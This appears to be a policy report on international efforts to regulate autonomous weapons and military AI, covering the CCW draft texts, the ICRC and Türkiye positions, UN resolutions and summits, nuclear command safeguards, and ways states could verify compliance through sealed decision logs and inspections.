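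States also disagreed about how to define the software updates that would require a new review. The December draft called for one after any change with a "significant impact" on how a weapon finds and attacks targets. By the last week the text used "substantial", and Mexico shared Belgium's concerns about that word, according to the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026). The chair replaced it with "material", which he considered more precise. If a supplier changes the software every two weeks, someone would still have to judge whether each change is material, and that would probably be the army that wants the update.

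Mexico also wanted tests that reflect the unpredictability of real combat. These would help catch software that works on a summer test range but fails in snow, though no test can cover tricks that an enemy has not yet invented. The ICRC asked for testing in "realistic and variable" environments for much the same reason.

The December draft called for instructions, understandable controls and staff trained to know what the weapon can and cannot do. It also called on states to reduce "automation bias", the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. This is good advice, but it would apply only to people such as an operator supervising an autonomous weapon. It would not cover an analyst who approves names on a list, because the list is not a weapon.

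Under the final part of the draft, responsibility would always remain with states, warring parties and people. States would have to ensure that individuals were held accountable and have effective internal mechanisms to investigate possible violations. The chair later trimmed one of these paragraphs, apparently the one on investigations, to avoid "interfering in internal matters". Even the fuller version would have left the investigation to the state that used the weapon, without requiring it to publish the result. South Africa's defence ministry could have complied with it and still withheld the Lohatla report. The December draft also did not require compensation for victims of an unforeseeable malfunction.

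### A stricter plan and a looser reading

The ICRC would keep most of the Geneva text and add to it. Since 2021 it has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would allow other autonomous weapons within limits on the type of target and the duration, area and scale of use.

In August 2026, the ICRC proposed wording for the ban on targeting people that would bar states from developing or using an autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The phrase closely follows the 1997 treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. Because a drone with a camera, unlike a mine, doesn't have to be close to its victim, the ICRC also covered any weapon whose "target profile" represents a person.

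*Target profiles* (2020), by the British campaign group Article 36, defines a target profile as the set of conditions under which a weapon will apply force. The profile might be a range of radio frequencies for a radar-hunting munition, or something warm, upright and moving at walking speed for a sentry gun.

The wording would leave some cases open to dispute. A munition that homes in on a particular kind of mobile phone follows a radio signal, but someone is normally carrying the phone, so the munition's target profile arguably represents a person. A munition that targets motorcycles is a harder case, because the rider is as exposed as a soldier on foot but a motorcycle is an object. The ICRC's second addition would help by limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military objects by nature, which would exclude most motorcycles.

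The ICRC also has practical reasons for banning autonomous weapons that target people. It fears that police, armed groups and criminals would acquire them. A treaty limited to war could do little about the police, but a ban on development would leave fewer of these weapons for anyone to buy.

Türkiye is at the other end of the debate. Its delegate said on 4 September that the word "must" in the text only reflected duties each state already had, and that "control" and "human judgement" created no new standards. Türkiye also did not want those terms to be read as requiring constant direct control. It insisted that a weapon could act autonomously within a mission a person had authorised beforehand, including to protect itself. It asked that nothing in the report oblige companies to share source code or training data. Türkiye has a stake in this because it makes the Kargu-2 drone.

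According to the United Nations transcript, Russia went further a week later, saying it saw no convincing argument for new bans or restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of control. Britain had argued earlier that existing law was sufficient but was more willing to discuss how to ensure human control, according to UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the UN.

The Turkish reading is legally coherent, since a government that had not joined a treaty on reviews could reasonably refuse to acquire the same duty through a non-binding report. But a treaty based on this reading would achieve almost nothing, because its requirements would bind only states that already had the same duties. A state could sign it without changing any of its army's procedures.

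### Four weapons under the three approaches

The table shows the differences using actual weapons. "Restricted" means that armies could use the weapon under conditions written for autonomous weapons, while "existing law only" means that they would face no conditions beyond existing law.

| Weapon | September 2026 text, as a treaty | ICRC proposal | Türkiye's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun that shoots down missiles | Restricted | Restricted | Existing law only |
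| Munition that hunts radars | Restricted | Restricted to military radars | Existing law only |
| Drone that finishes its strike after losing its link | Left out if a person chose the target | Left out if a person chose the target | Left out if a person chose the target |
| Sentry gun that fires at people | Restricted, or banned if it cannot obey the laws of war | Banned | Existing law only |

Warships carry missile-defence guns such as the American Phalanx, which has its own radar. In automatic mode, the gun measures the speed and course of approaching objects, picks out those that behave like missiles and fires at them. It is an autonomous weapon under the September text because it identifies, selects and engages targets. The chair reads the text as covering the gun even when the crew has switched it to manual, because it can still work alone.

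Nobody in the debate seriously wants to ban a ship's defensive gun. It guards a small space for a short time, its targets are military by nature, and sailors can turn it off, so it would easily meet both the Geneva conditions and the ICRC's at sea. Some governments would prefer to exclude such weapons from the definition, but the argument for including them is that defensive systems also make mistakes. During the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Rules on testing and supervision would have been relevant to the Patriots, and they would place little burden on the operators of a well-run ship's gun.

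Israel's Harpy is the usual example of a munition that hunts radars. It flies over an area, listens for radar signals that match a stored list, and dives on the source when it detects one. The crew chooses the list and the area, but the munition finds the particular radar, so it counts as an autonomous weapon under both the Geneva text and the ICRC's approach.

Neither the ICRC's test nor the Geneva text would ban the munition outright. The ICRC gives military radar as an example of a target that is military by nature, and having a crew inside would not change that. But if the munition's stored list included signals that civilian ships or airports also use, it would fail the ICRC's test, and the people launching it might be unable to meet the Geneva text's requirement to anticipate its effects. The munition might find only air-defence radars during twenty minutes over a front line, but it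 might encounter almost any kind of radar during several hours over a coast. The Geneva text would require the people launching it to consider this but would not set a time limit.

**The drone that loses its link.** Both sides in Ukraine use last-stage guidance, which steers a drone to its target after it loses its link to the pilot. Because the pilot chose a specific vehicle before jamming cut the link, the drone falls outside the definition, and the result is the same under all three approaches.

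The case is harder if the software can choose a new target. Suppose the target vehicle drives behind some trees and two similar vehicles come out. One drone might abandon the attack and crash in a field, while another might attack whichever vehicle looks more like a tank. The second drone has selected a target by itself, and on the chair's reading it was an autonomous weapon from the start because it was capable of doing so. A manufacturer could keep its product outside the treaty by making the software abandon the attack whenever it loses the original target, so the treaty would have a useful effect even on a weapon it does not formally cover.

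Excluding the simpler drone also has a drawback. Once the link fails, the pilot cannot call off the attack if a child runs into the road. If the link fails in the last few hundred metres, the pilot is without control for only seconds, and the operator of an ordinary guided missile may have the same problem. A longer gap makes it harder to justify leaving the drone out of a treaty about human control.

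The three approaches differ most sharply on sentry guns, such as the guard robots South Korea has placed on its border with North Korea. These guns monitor a strip of land with cameras and heat sensors, and they shoot at people who enter if their owner allows them to fire without approval.

The ICRC would ban a sentry gun that fires automatically when it detects a person, and would also ban developing one. A sentry gun that always waits for an operator to approve the shot would remain legal. A gun that can switch between the two modes would probably be illegal even if nobody had ever used its automatic mode, because the ban covers weapons "designed" to fire automatically at people.

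Under the September text, the state that owns the gun could argue that the gun is lawful because the strip is fenced and mined, no civilians live there, an operator is watching, and the gun covers a fixed area. The best reply is that a soldier who crosses the strip to surrender has a right to live, and a sensor may not be able to tell surrender from attack. If it can't, the gun cannot comply with the laws of war and belongs in the first tier. A court might accept that argument, but the state would decide first, in a review it need not publish.

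Türkiye's reading would leave the owner with the same argument and fewer new duties.

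## Could a treaty cover military AI that is not a weapon?

The delegation in Arusha asked for rules on all military use of AI. Unlike a treaty on autonomous weapons, such rules could have covered the strike on the school in Minab and the target lists in Gaza. States could write binding rules for some military software, particularly programs that propose targets and systems that inform nuclear decisions. A single treaty on all military AI is much less likely, and so far most governments have agreed only to keep discussing it.

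### Software that never fires

An army planning to seize a bridge could use AI to translate intercepted phone calls and flag signs that an enemy headquarters is moving. It could also use AI to look for flaws in the software that runs the enemy's railways, have a language model draft plans for the crossing, and use a targeting program to rank the buildings to strike beforehand. None of these programs is an autonomous weapon under the Geneva definition, because none of them attacks anything by itself.

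Military AI programs that are not weapons can contribute to civilian deaths in different ways. A mistranslated call could put an apartment block on the target list, and a failure in railway signalling could make two passenger trains collide. A rule that suits one program may be useless for another. For example, an officer can check each building against a second source before a strike, but nobody can check every sentence in a million intercepted calls that way.

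Cyber operations come closest to the definition of an autonomous weapon. A program that found a flaw, selected a power station and shut it down without human approval would behave much like one. But the UN has a separate forum for cyber operations. In November 2025 the First Committee endorsed, without a vote, a permanent "Global Mechanism" on the security of information technology, as UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025) records. The mechanism works by consensus, which gives every state a veto, and states that value that veto would probably resist moving the subject into an AI treaty.

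In nuclear forces, the more immediate worry is the warning systems leaders use to tell whether an attack has begun. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to start with so few. He was right, and sunlight reflecting off clouds had apparently triggered the alarm. Better software might have avoided that error, but an officer today could find it harder to overrule a program that combined data from dozens of sensors and reported 97% confidence.

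Robin Geiss, head of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), said in October 2026 that "the margin for human judgment is increasingly narrow", including in the nuclear domain. According to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), he added that AI is entering so many areas, such as early warning, that it is hard to say at what point people lose control.

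### Three resolutions and a conversation

The UN General Assembly took up military AI beyond weapons in 2024, when the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored a resolution asking Secretary-General António Guterres to collect states' views. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that only 31 states replied, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons. They think the difference shows that states have more developed positions on autonomous weapons. In his June 2025 report, Guterres recommended steps towards a dedicated UN process on military AI.

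The Assembly passed its second resolution in December 2025 by 167 votes to five, with five abstentions. Its main new element was the three-day exchange in Geneva the following June. The Dutch delegate promised a "step by step approach" and said the sponsors did "not presume a fixed endpoint", so governments could vote yes whether or not they wanted a treaty.

The United States, which had voted for the 2024 resolution, opposed this one, as did Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The US delegate told the First Committee that the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". Russia objected that the sponsors were promoting a Western approach and exaggerating the risks, since AI could also reduce errors.

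The United States did not attend the June exchanges. Klare reports that those who did discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia rejected any binding measure. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that most states wanted a new UN process open to everyone, and that many had in mind an open-ended working group, which any member state can join. China supported a new process. Russia said it could accept a dialogue run by consensus and proposed the UN Disarmament Commission as the forum. The commission had been unable to meet formally that year because the United States opposed putting emerging technologies on its agenda.

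On 30 October 2026 the First Committee adopted a third resolution with 171 votes in favour, up from 163 in its vote a year earlier. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. That sounds firmer than an informal exchange but is not a negotiation. The committee may have been cautious because it voted three weeks before the Geneva conference settled the future of the weapons talks.

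None of the three resolutions is legally binding. They show that most governments accept the UN as a place to discuss military AI, but a vote for dialogue is poor evidence that a government would join a treaty.

### Summits with fewer signatures

The Netherlands also started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which bring together governments, companies and researchers. The texts endorsed at these summits are all voluntary. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call for responsible use. In Seoul in 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed principles on matters such as testing, training and human responsibility, and neither China nor the United States signed.

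The organisers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, and Russia calls the process "destructive". Just Security reports that Kenya will host the next summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

In 2023 the United States introduced its own voluntary text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 states endorsed. Those states pledged to review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee its riskiest uses, test it, train the people who use it, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. These sensible commitments apply to targeting software as well as weapons. But the United States has since suspended its work on the declaration, so it is no longer recruiting other states.

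Some governments dislike the word "responsible". Mexico voted for the 2025 resolution but complained that the sponsors kept using the term before states had agreed on its meaning. Mexico also wanted a clear reference to human control.

### Human control of nuclear weapons, and the talks in Shenzhen

Governments have found it easier to agree on nuclear weapons, at least in principle. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use them. Guterres asked all nuclear-armed states for a similar commitment in his 2025 report.

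A promise that people will make the final decision to launch doesn't cover warning systems. If Petrov had passed the alarm on, people would still have decided whether to launch, but based on a false report. An early draft of the American declaration went further, calling for human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions, which would cover warning as well as launch. The Americans dropped the passage from the final declaration, though the Seoul blueprint included similar wording.

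In December 2025 the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications, including systems that use AI. According to the United Nations, 118 states voted in favour and nine against, while 44 abstained. The opponents included six of the nine countries with nuclear weapons: France, Britain, the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea. France, Britain and the United States had already promised in 2022 to keep people in control of the use of nuclear weapons, so they were probably not rejecting the principle, but their votes do show that they have little wish for the UN to supervise it.

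Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, while the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

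If Bessent's account is accurate, the agreement would cover targeting software as well as weapons, which is more than the Geneva talks have attempted. It would also be very easy to comply with, since even a 20-second approval involves a human.

### What South Africa supported

There is little record of South Africa's part in these efforts. Bruun and colleagues name the ten states that opposed the December 2025 resolution on military AI or abstained. South Africa is not among them, so it either missed the vote or, more likely, voted in favour. Their list of the main co-sponsors includes Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, but not South Africa.

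South Africa was not among the nine opponents of the nuclear resolution, and it probably voted yes, given its support for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. It does not appear to have joined the American declaration, and its position on the three summit texts is unclear. So the Arusha delegation asked for a treaty in a field where its government had mostly followed others. The Nairobi summit would be a convenient place for South Africa to explain what it wants.

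### Why a broad treaty is hard to write

After years of argument, the Geneva group has only a provisional definition of an autonomous weapon. Defining military AI is harder. Belarus complained in 2025 that the General Assembly's resolution did not define its key concepts. Under a broad definition, the treaty would cover an autopilot. If it covered only software that learns from data, an army could avoid it by producing the same target list with hand-written rules.

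A better solution is to regulate what the software does. Many states told Guterres that rules should address the use of AI instead of the technology. A treaty could then cover any software that proposes people or places to attack, however it works. That scope might include an ordinary database, which seems right because an out-of-date entry was enough to make a school a target.

States also disagree about which law applies. The United States, Russia and India object to applying human rights law to military AI, and India argues that only the laws of war govern armed conflict. In the committee, the operative paragraph that mentioned human rights law drew 12 abstentions, more than any other paragraph put to a separate vote, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

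Much of the software is also civilian. The Claude model used with Maven in the Iran war is a commercial product, and businesses use such models to summarise contracts. No treaty could ban a program just because an army might use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial solution. It allows factories to make toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes but treats the same chemicals as weapons when someone intends them for a prohibited purpose. An AI treaty could likewise allow the model but regulate its use in choosing targets.

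That would put the duties on armed forces, which may not understand how a supplier built its product. Geiss says companies' design decisions determine whether military AI is reliable and can operate in line with international law. UNIDIR is writing guidelines for these companies, but they will be voluntary. The UN's new scientific panel on AI could help assess general-purpose models, but its mandate covers only non-military uses.

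Secrecy is an obstacle even before states start to draft. Investigators can learn something from a drone's wreckage, as they did in Zaporizhzhia, but software that recommended a target leaves no physical evidence at the site of a strike. Governments without such software would be negotiating with governments that know far more about it, an imbalance Mexico raised in the First Committee. The better-informed governments would have little reason to correct a rule that failed to cover the programs they use.

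### One treaty, a framework, or a weapons treaty with voluntary rules

A single broad treaty is closest to what the delegation in Arusha requested. Under a weapons treaty, an army might be able to take a swarm outside the rules by having an officer approve each of its choices, even if the officer spent only two seconds on each. The main advantage of a broad treaty is that it would close this gap by covering target recommendations as well.

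But negotiators would have to agree on rules for fuel trucks, spying and missile warning in one treaty, and a dispute over any of them could delay the others. The rules might also be too vague or too strict. A duty to use AI "responsibly" would change little. A ban on AI in all targeting systems, which participants considered in June, could remove useful safeguards, such as the alerts about outdated intelligence that people reportedly ignored before the Minab strike.

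States could agree on a framework treaty first and add protocols later. The framework would set out general principles and require regular meetings, and each protocol would cover one use of military AI. This approach worked well for the ozone layer. The 1985 Vienna Convention required little, but the 1987 Montreal Protocol limited ozone-depleting chemicals, and governments later tightened those limits. The first military AI protocol could cover nuclear decisions, where states' positions are closest, and the next could cover targeting software.

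States might never agree on the protocols. Few companies made the ozone-depleting chemicals, and they soon had substitutes to sell, but armies have no obvious substitute for software that searches images in seconds. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is itself a framework, and its members have not added a protocol since 2003. Much would also depend on the decision rule. Just Security suggests that a process requiring consensus might attract the United States and Russia, because they could block anything they disliked. That would bring them into the negotiations but repeat the problem with the CCW talks in Geneva, where any state can block an agreement.

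The remaining design, a binding treaty on autonomous weapons with voluntary norms for other military AI, would build most directly on existing work, since the weapons talks already have a text. Governments can revise voluntary norms quickly as software changes, and companies can help write them. The United States told the First Committee that it welcomed engagement on military AI outside the UN, so it might at least discuss such norms.

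Both halves of this design are fragile, however, because any future rules on weapons may not be binding and fewer states have been signing the summit texts. The American reversals between 2024 and 2026 show how easily a new government can abandon a voluntary commitment. The design would also apply its weakest rules to target-recommendation software, which has probably contributed to far more deaths than autonomous weapons have.

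A weapons treaty alongside voluntary norms is still the most likely of the three options because states have already begun work on both. A framework would suit the Arusha call better, provided states agreed on the first protocol at the same time and did not require consensus for later ones.

Negotiators could also add a little from the broader designs to the weapons treaty. With a few more sentences, they could extend the December 2025 draft's passage on automation bias to anyone who approves a target proposed by software, and require a record of what that person checked. This would not require defining AI or affect the fuel trucks. But the Geneva group's mandate covers only autonomous weapons, and any one government could block an attempt to widen it.

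## Could anyone check that states obey such a treaty?

Nobody could confirm in advance that a drone will never choose its own target, because its owner could change the software the day after an inspection. Outsiders would have a better chance of finding out after an attack whether a person ordered it, provided the army kept a record it could not secretly rewrite and then handed it over. The Geneva talks produced little that would make an army keep such a record or share it. The CCW GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 did not provide for international inspectors, and the group later cut a traceability requirement that the ICRC had called essential.

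### The same aircraft with different software

An inspector who opens an armed drone might find the same camera, processor, radio and warhead whether its software waits for a pilot's command or attacks as soon as it recognises a target. Altmann (2024) explains in *Verification Is Possible* why ordinary inspection therefore doesn't work. Armies would consider a request to read the code far too intrusive, and even if they agreed, technicians could load a different version after the inspectors left. The difference is even smaller in drones that already steer themselves to the target in the last stage of flight, since a programmer might only have to remove the step in which the pilot picks the target.

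Nuclear weapons are easier to inspect than military AI because inspectors can measure physical features that a software update can't change. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside but had different warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told the two apart with a neutron detector.

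Chemical weapons inspectors can also look for physical evidence. States have declared 97 production facilities under the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that inspectors visit declared sites, test samples for traces of chemical agents, and compare trade and factory records with states' reports. But once someone has overwritten a banned program on a drone, the drone's processor may hold no trace of it.

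Even these systems have large gaps. Members of the chemical treaty can demand a surprise "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a 2021 source saying none had taken place. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each until it expired in February 2026. Its inspectors could use only simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear, according to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024). Nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University. An autonomous weapons treaty with weak checks would therefore not be unusual.

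### Sealed records of human decisions

The most developed proposal is to check the decision to attack instead of inspecting the drone. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) suggested that every control station record what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and commander. The weapon would separately record when it fired. The army would keep both recordings.

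A device at the control station would then run the recording through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short code. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) uses a common hash function to turn the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis into 64 characters. Changing a single letter would produce a completely different code, and nobody can work back from the code to the text. An international treaty organisation would collect the codes, which would reveal nothing useful to an enemy. Months later it could ask for a recording, hash it again and check whether the codes matched.

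Altmann suggests examining a random sample of recordings. If 5% of an army's recordings showed attacks that no person had properly ordered, the organisation would have less than a 1% chance of finding none of them in a sample of 100.

But the organisation can sample only the attacks that the army recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a version of this point for software agents that do things like send email. If the people being checked write the log, no signature or hash can show it is complete, because a log that omits an event can look just like one from a day when the event never happened. The paper cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which a hash-chained log caught none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the system caught all 28.

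In a war, the outside log would have to come from satellites, witnesses and wreckage. If witnesses documented 300 drone strikes in a district and the army had codes for only 200, investigators would know to ask about the other 100, but they would still miss strikes that nobody saw.

The recording device must also be trustworthy. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares such devices to an aircraft's flight recorder, which investigators trust because someone other than the airline seals it and controls how it is opened. Gubrud and Altmann wanted a "glass box" whose design everyone could examine, with regular inspections to check that it still worked.

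Altmann calls the cost negligible compared with the cost of the weapons, and says armies already routinely record remote-controlled attacks. That may be true of large drones, but Russia and Ukraine have each built more than a million drones, many of them cheap and meant for a single flight. Registering and inspecting a glass box on every drone would be impractical, so a workable scheme would probably put the boxes only in control stations.

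The scheme also assumes a stricter treaty than the one under discussion in Geneva. It checks whether a person ordered each attack, whereas the September 2026 text would let some weapons choose targets within limits. For those weapons, the record would need to show the permitted targets, search area, hours and software version at launch. None of this is ready to use. In 2024, eleven years after the original proposal, Altmann still listed building the boxes and studying ways to cheat as future work.

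### Inspecting the machine

A ban on all armed drones would be fairly easy to check, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, machine guns and the mounting points for missiles. But around 40 countries already own armed drones, and Altmann accepts that they won't give them up soon.

Negotiators could limit flight time or payload instead. A drone that can fly for only twenty minutes has little time to search for targets, and a small warhead does less damage if the software picks the wrong one. Inspectors could check both limits by weighing the parts and watching a test flight. The owner could fit a larger battery or warhead after the inspectors left, though a drone built without room for one would be harder to convert. The larger problem is that the limits would also apply to remotely piloted drones, which armies want to fly further and carry more.

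States could also build permitted weapons so that inspectors can recognise them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that Hickey draws this lesson from the INF Treaty. In Mittelsteadt's practical version, inspectors would examine only the part of a drone that releases the weapon and trace where its instructions come from. Navigation software could send that part coordinates, but a simple checkpoint would block any order to fire that did not come from a person. The army could keep the rest of the code secret.

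This would reveal whether software can fire the weapon without a human command. But many drones aren't built in separate parts like this, and redesigning them could take years. The checkpoint is also software, so an army could replace it. Mittelsteadt suggests a device that regularly hashes the code and sends the result to an observer, but few armies would accept this on an aircraft that is meant to avoid transmitting. The checkpoint would also be of little use on a drone that attacks by crashing into its target, because such a drone has no weapon release separate from its steering.

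Looking for an AI chip is less intrusive. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) considers the absence of such a chip strong evidence that a drone is not autonomous. Mittelsteadt is more cautious, because an ordinary processor may be enough to make a small drone autonomous. That caution seems right for cheap drones. Finding a chip also proves little, since guidance in the last stage of flight may use the same chip.

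### Reviews, test ranges and parts

The December draft encouraged states to exchange "relevant practices" on weapons reviews voluntarily, subject to military and commercial secrecy. A treaty could oblige them to publish a summary of each review, including which version of a weapon they reviewed, under what conditions they tested it and how it failed. This would at least show which governments review their weapons. A government could still publish a flattering summary, or change the software afterwards.

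*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering each system's software state and tying its review to that state. If the register held a hash of the approved code, inspectors with access to a drone could tell whether it was running that version. The hash would not disclose source code or training data, which Türkiye objects to sharing. But the hash would not show what had changed, because correcting a spelling mistake and removing the requirement for a pilot's approval would both produce a different hash.

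Inspectors could also visit test sites. Gubrud and Altmann argue that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive trials, which would be hard to hide. Inspectors might, for example, see a swarm attack dummy tanks without a human operator. The argument is reasonable for large swarms but weak for cheap drones such as the Molniya. Kallenborn notes that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home. Developers can also do some of their testing in simulators, and Russia may have tested some of its weapons on Ukrainian targets.

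States could also try to stop the weapons earlier by controlling their components. *LAWS and Export Control Regimes* (2020), by iPRAW, an international group of scientists, finds software particularly difficult to control. Customs officers can hold a shipment of processors but not a program sent by email. Processors also get through, as the Nvidia computers in Russian drones showed.

More optimistic writers often have another kind of AI in mind. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that with enough preparation, states could manage the problem of checking AI agreements about as well as they managed it for nuclear ones. But the paper mainly considers AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips. Governments can plausibly count those in a data centre, whereas a drone needs only one small computer of a kind also used in civilian robots.

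### A strike on a minibus

Investigators could examine suspect strikes instead of inspecting every drone. Kallenborn would look for reactions too fast for a person, swarms too large for the available operators, and clues in the wreckage. Intercepted orders could also help. None of these signs is conclusive. For example, a hundred drones can fly routes that people programmed in advance, without choosing any targets themselves.

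In a hypothetical case, a small drone hits a moving minibus and kills nine civilians. The government that launched it says a pilot saw soldiers board the minibus and chose it as the target. The other side says nobody was flying the drone.

The investigators start with the wreckage. If the drone had no antenna or fibre-optic cable, the claim that a pilot was flying it is almost certainly false. It is also unlikely that the drone was flying to fixed coordinates, because the minibus was moving. If they find a radio and an AI chip, the drone could have been autonomous, or a pilot could have picked the minibus and let last-stage guidance steer the drone into it. The fire may have destroyed the drone's memory, or encryption may prevent the investigators from reading it. The wreckage also probably comes from the victims' government, which has an interest in what they conclude.

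Investigators could use the army's log to settle the matter, but it would have to show the minibus on the operator's screen and a command selecting it at, say, 11:05. The drone's record would also have to show that it received this command before it began its attack. Since the drone destroyed itself, it would have had to send that record to the control station beforehand, as Altmann suggests. The army would hold the recordings, and the treaty organisation would hold only their hash codes. If the recordings still produced the same codes, investigators could be fairly confident that nobody had edited them since the attack.

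They would know that someone at the console had ordered the strike, but they might not know whether that person could see who was aboard or had time to think. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues more generally that a basic log shows what a system did, but not whether a human had the authority and time to intervene. The log would need to include when the minibus first appeared on the screen and how long the operator then had to call off the attack.

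If the government refused to hand over its recordings, the codes would still provide some evidence. A matching code on the console and in the drone's record would show that the two had been in contact. This would support the claim that a pilot was involved, but it would not show what was on the screen. If there was no code for 11:05, the army might have switched off the recorder or used an unregistered drone, or someone else might have launched the drone. In Zhao's terms, the claim that a person chose the target would be "undecidable".

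A treaty could make refusal itself a violation. Investigators could then prove that the government broke the recording rule even if they could not prove that the drone was autonomous. Zhao similarly treats a lost log as a record-keeping failure that auditors should report separately from the main question.

Without such a rule, the dispute could end like the one over the Kargu-2 drone in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone autonomously there, but acknowledged that Turkish systems were capable of it. Outsiders had no attack records they could use to settle the dispute.

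### Would cheats win?

Opponents can argue that a treaty nobody can check would disarm only the states that obey it. Altmann takes this danger seriously because a side that secretly kept banned weapons could defeat one that gave them up, and fear of this would tempt both sides to cheat. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". But Altmann also says governments have sometimes used the difficulty of verification as a pretext for rejecting arms control.

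States do obey some rules without inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on blinding lasers and on "dumdum" bullets, which expand inside the body. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions require more of states, including regular reports, and campaigners monitor compliance. But the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification system.

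The difference probably has a lot to do with how much a state gains by cheating. An army gains little from bullets that cause worse wounds, whereas Soviet leaders evidently thought germ weapons could matter in a major war. The gain from autonomous weapons also varies. A border post with an automatic sentry gun is not much stronger than one where a guard approves each shot, but a swarm that keeps hunting tanks after the enemy has jammed its radios could decide a battle.

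Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, said verification is good enough if it detects any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the violator its benefit. A few drones with illegal software would not change the course of a war, but a fleet of 50,000 might. Because other states could not see the software until the army used it, they might learn of the violation only when they were attacked.

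The complying side's losses would then depend on how quickly it could respond in kind. If the treaty banned only use, that side might have similar software ready and could load it within days. It might have to start from nothing if development were banned too, so the broader ban that campaigners want needs much stronger checks. The Geneva group removed design and development from its text, which weakened the rules but also made cheating less dangerous.

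Most laws of war restrict how armies fight rather than what they own, and no inspectors check compliance. Soldiers must spare an enemy who surrenders, for instance, though often no outsider sees whether they do. This is a good reason to accept limits on the use of autonomous weapons without perfect verification, but a weaker reason to give up a weapon that could win a war for a rival who secretly kept it.

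### Which duties are easiest to check?

Anyone can check whether a state has passed a law, set up an office to review weapons or published a report. Inspectors could also test a required shutdown timer by launching a few drones and waiting to see whether they shut down on time. Sentry guns on a border are easier to watch than drones because they stay in one place, but a hidden software mode would be just as hard to rule out.

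A ban on exports would be moderately easy to enforce, since exported weapons tend to turn up in wreckage abroad, where others can examine them. Kallenborn points to Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces the parts of captured weapons to their origins.

Limits on where and how long a weapon may search are harder to check, and how hard depends largely on the treaty's wording. If the treaty limited searches to one hour, a strike three hours after a documented launch would clearly violate it. The December draft set no maximum, so a government could defend the same three-hour search under it, even after handing over every record.

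The ban on weapons that significantly change their own mission by learning in flight would be difficult to verify for drones that destroy themselves. Inspectors could hash a drone's software before launch, but the software would be destroyed with the drone, so they couldn't check whether it had changed.

The duty to exercise human judgement is the hardest to check. A recording can show that an operator looked at a target for forty seconds, but not what the operator understood or whether the commander had properly weighed the risk to civilians. Negotiators could require steps that leave evidence, such as a minimum viewing time and a second source for each target, but an operator could still meet the viewing time without assessing the target.

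## Which governments want a treaty, and why did the November 2026 talks not begin one?

About 100 governments wanted the November 2026 conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to start work on binding rules for autonomous weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". At 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, after a night of rewriting, delegates settled for two more years of work on an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

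### Votes at the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly has considered autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its members vote on each resolution twice, first in the First Committee and some weeks later in the full Assembly (the plenary). The two totals differ partly because some delegations miss one of the votes.

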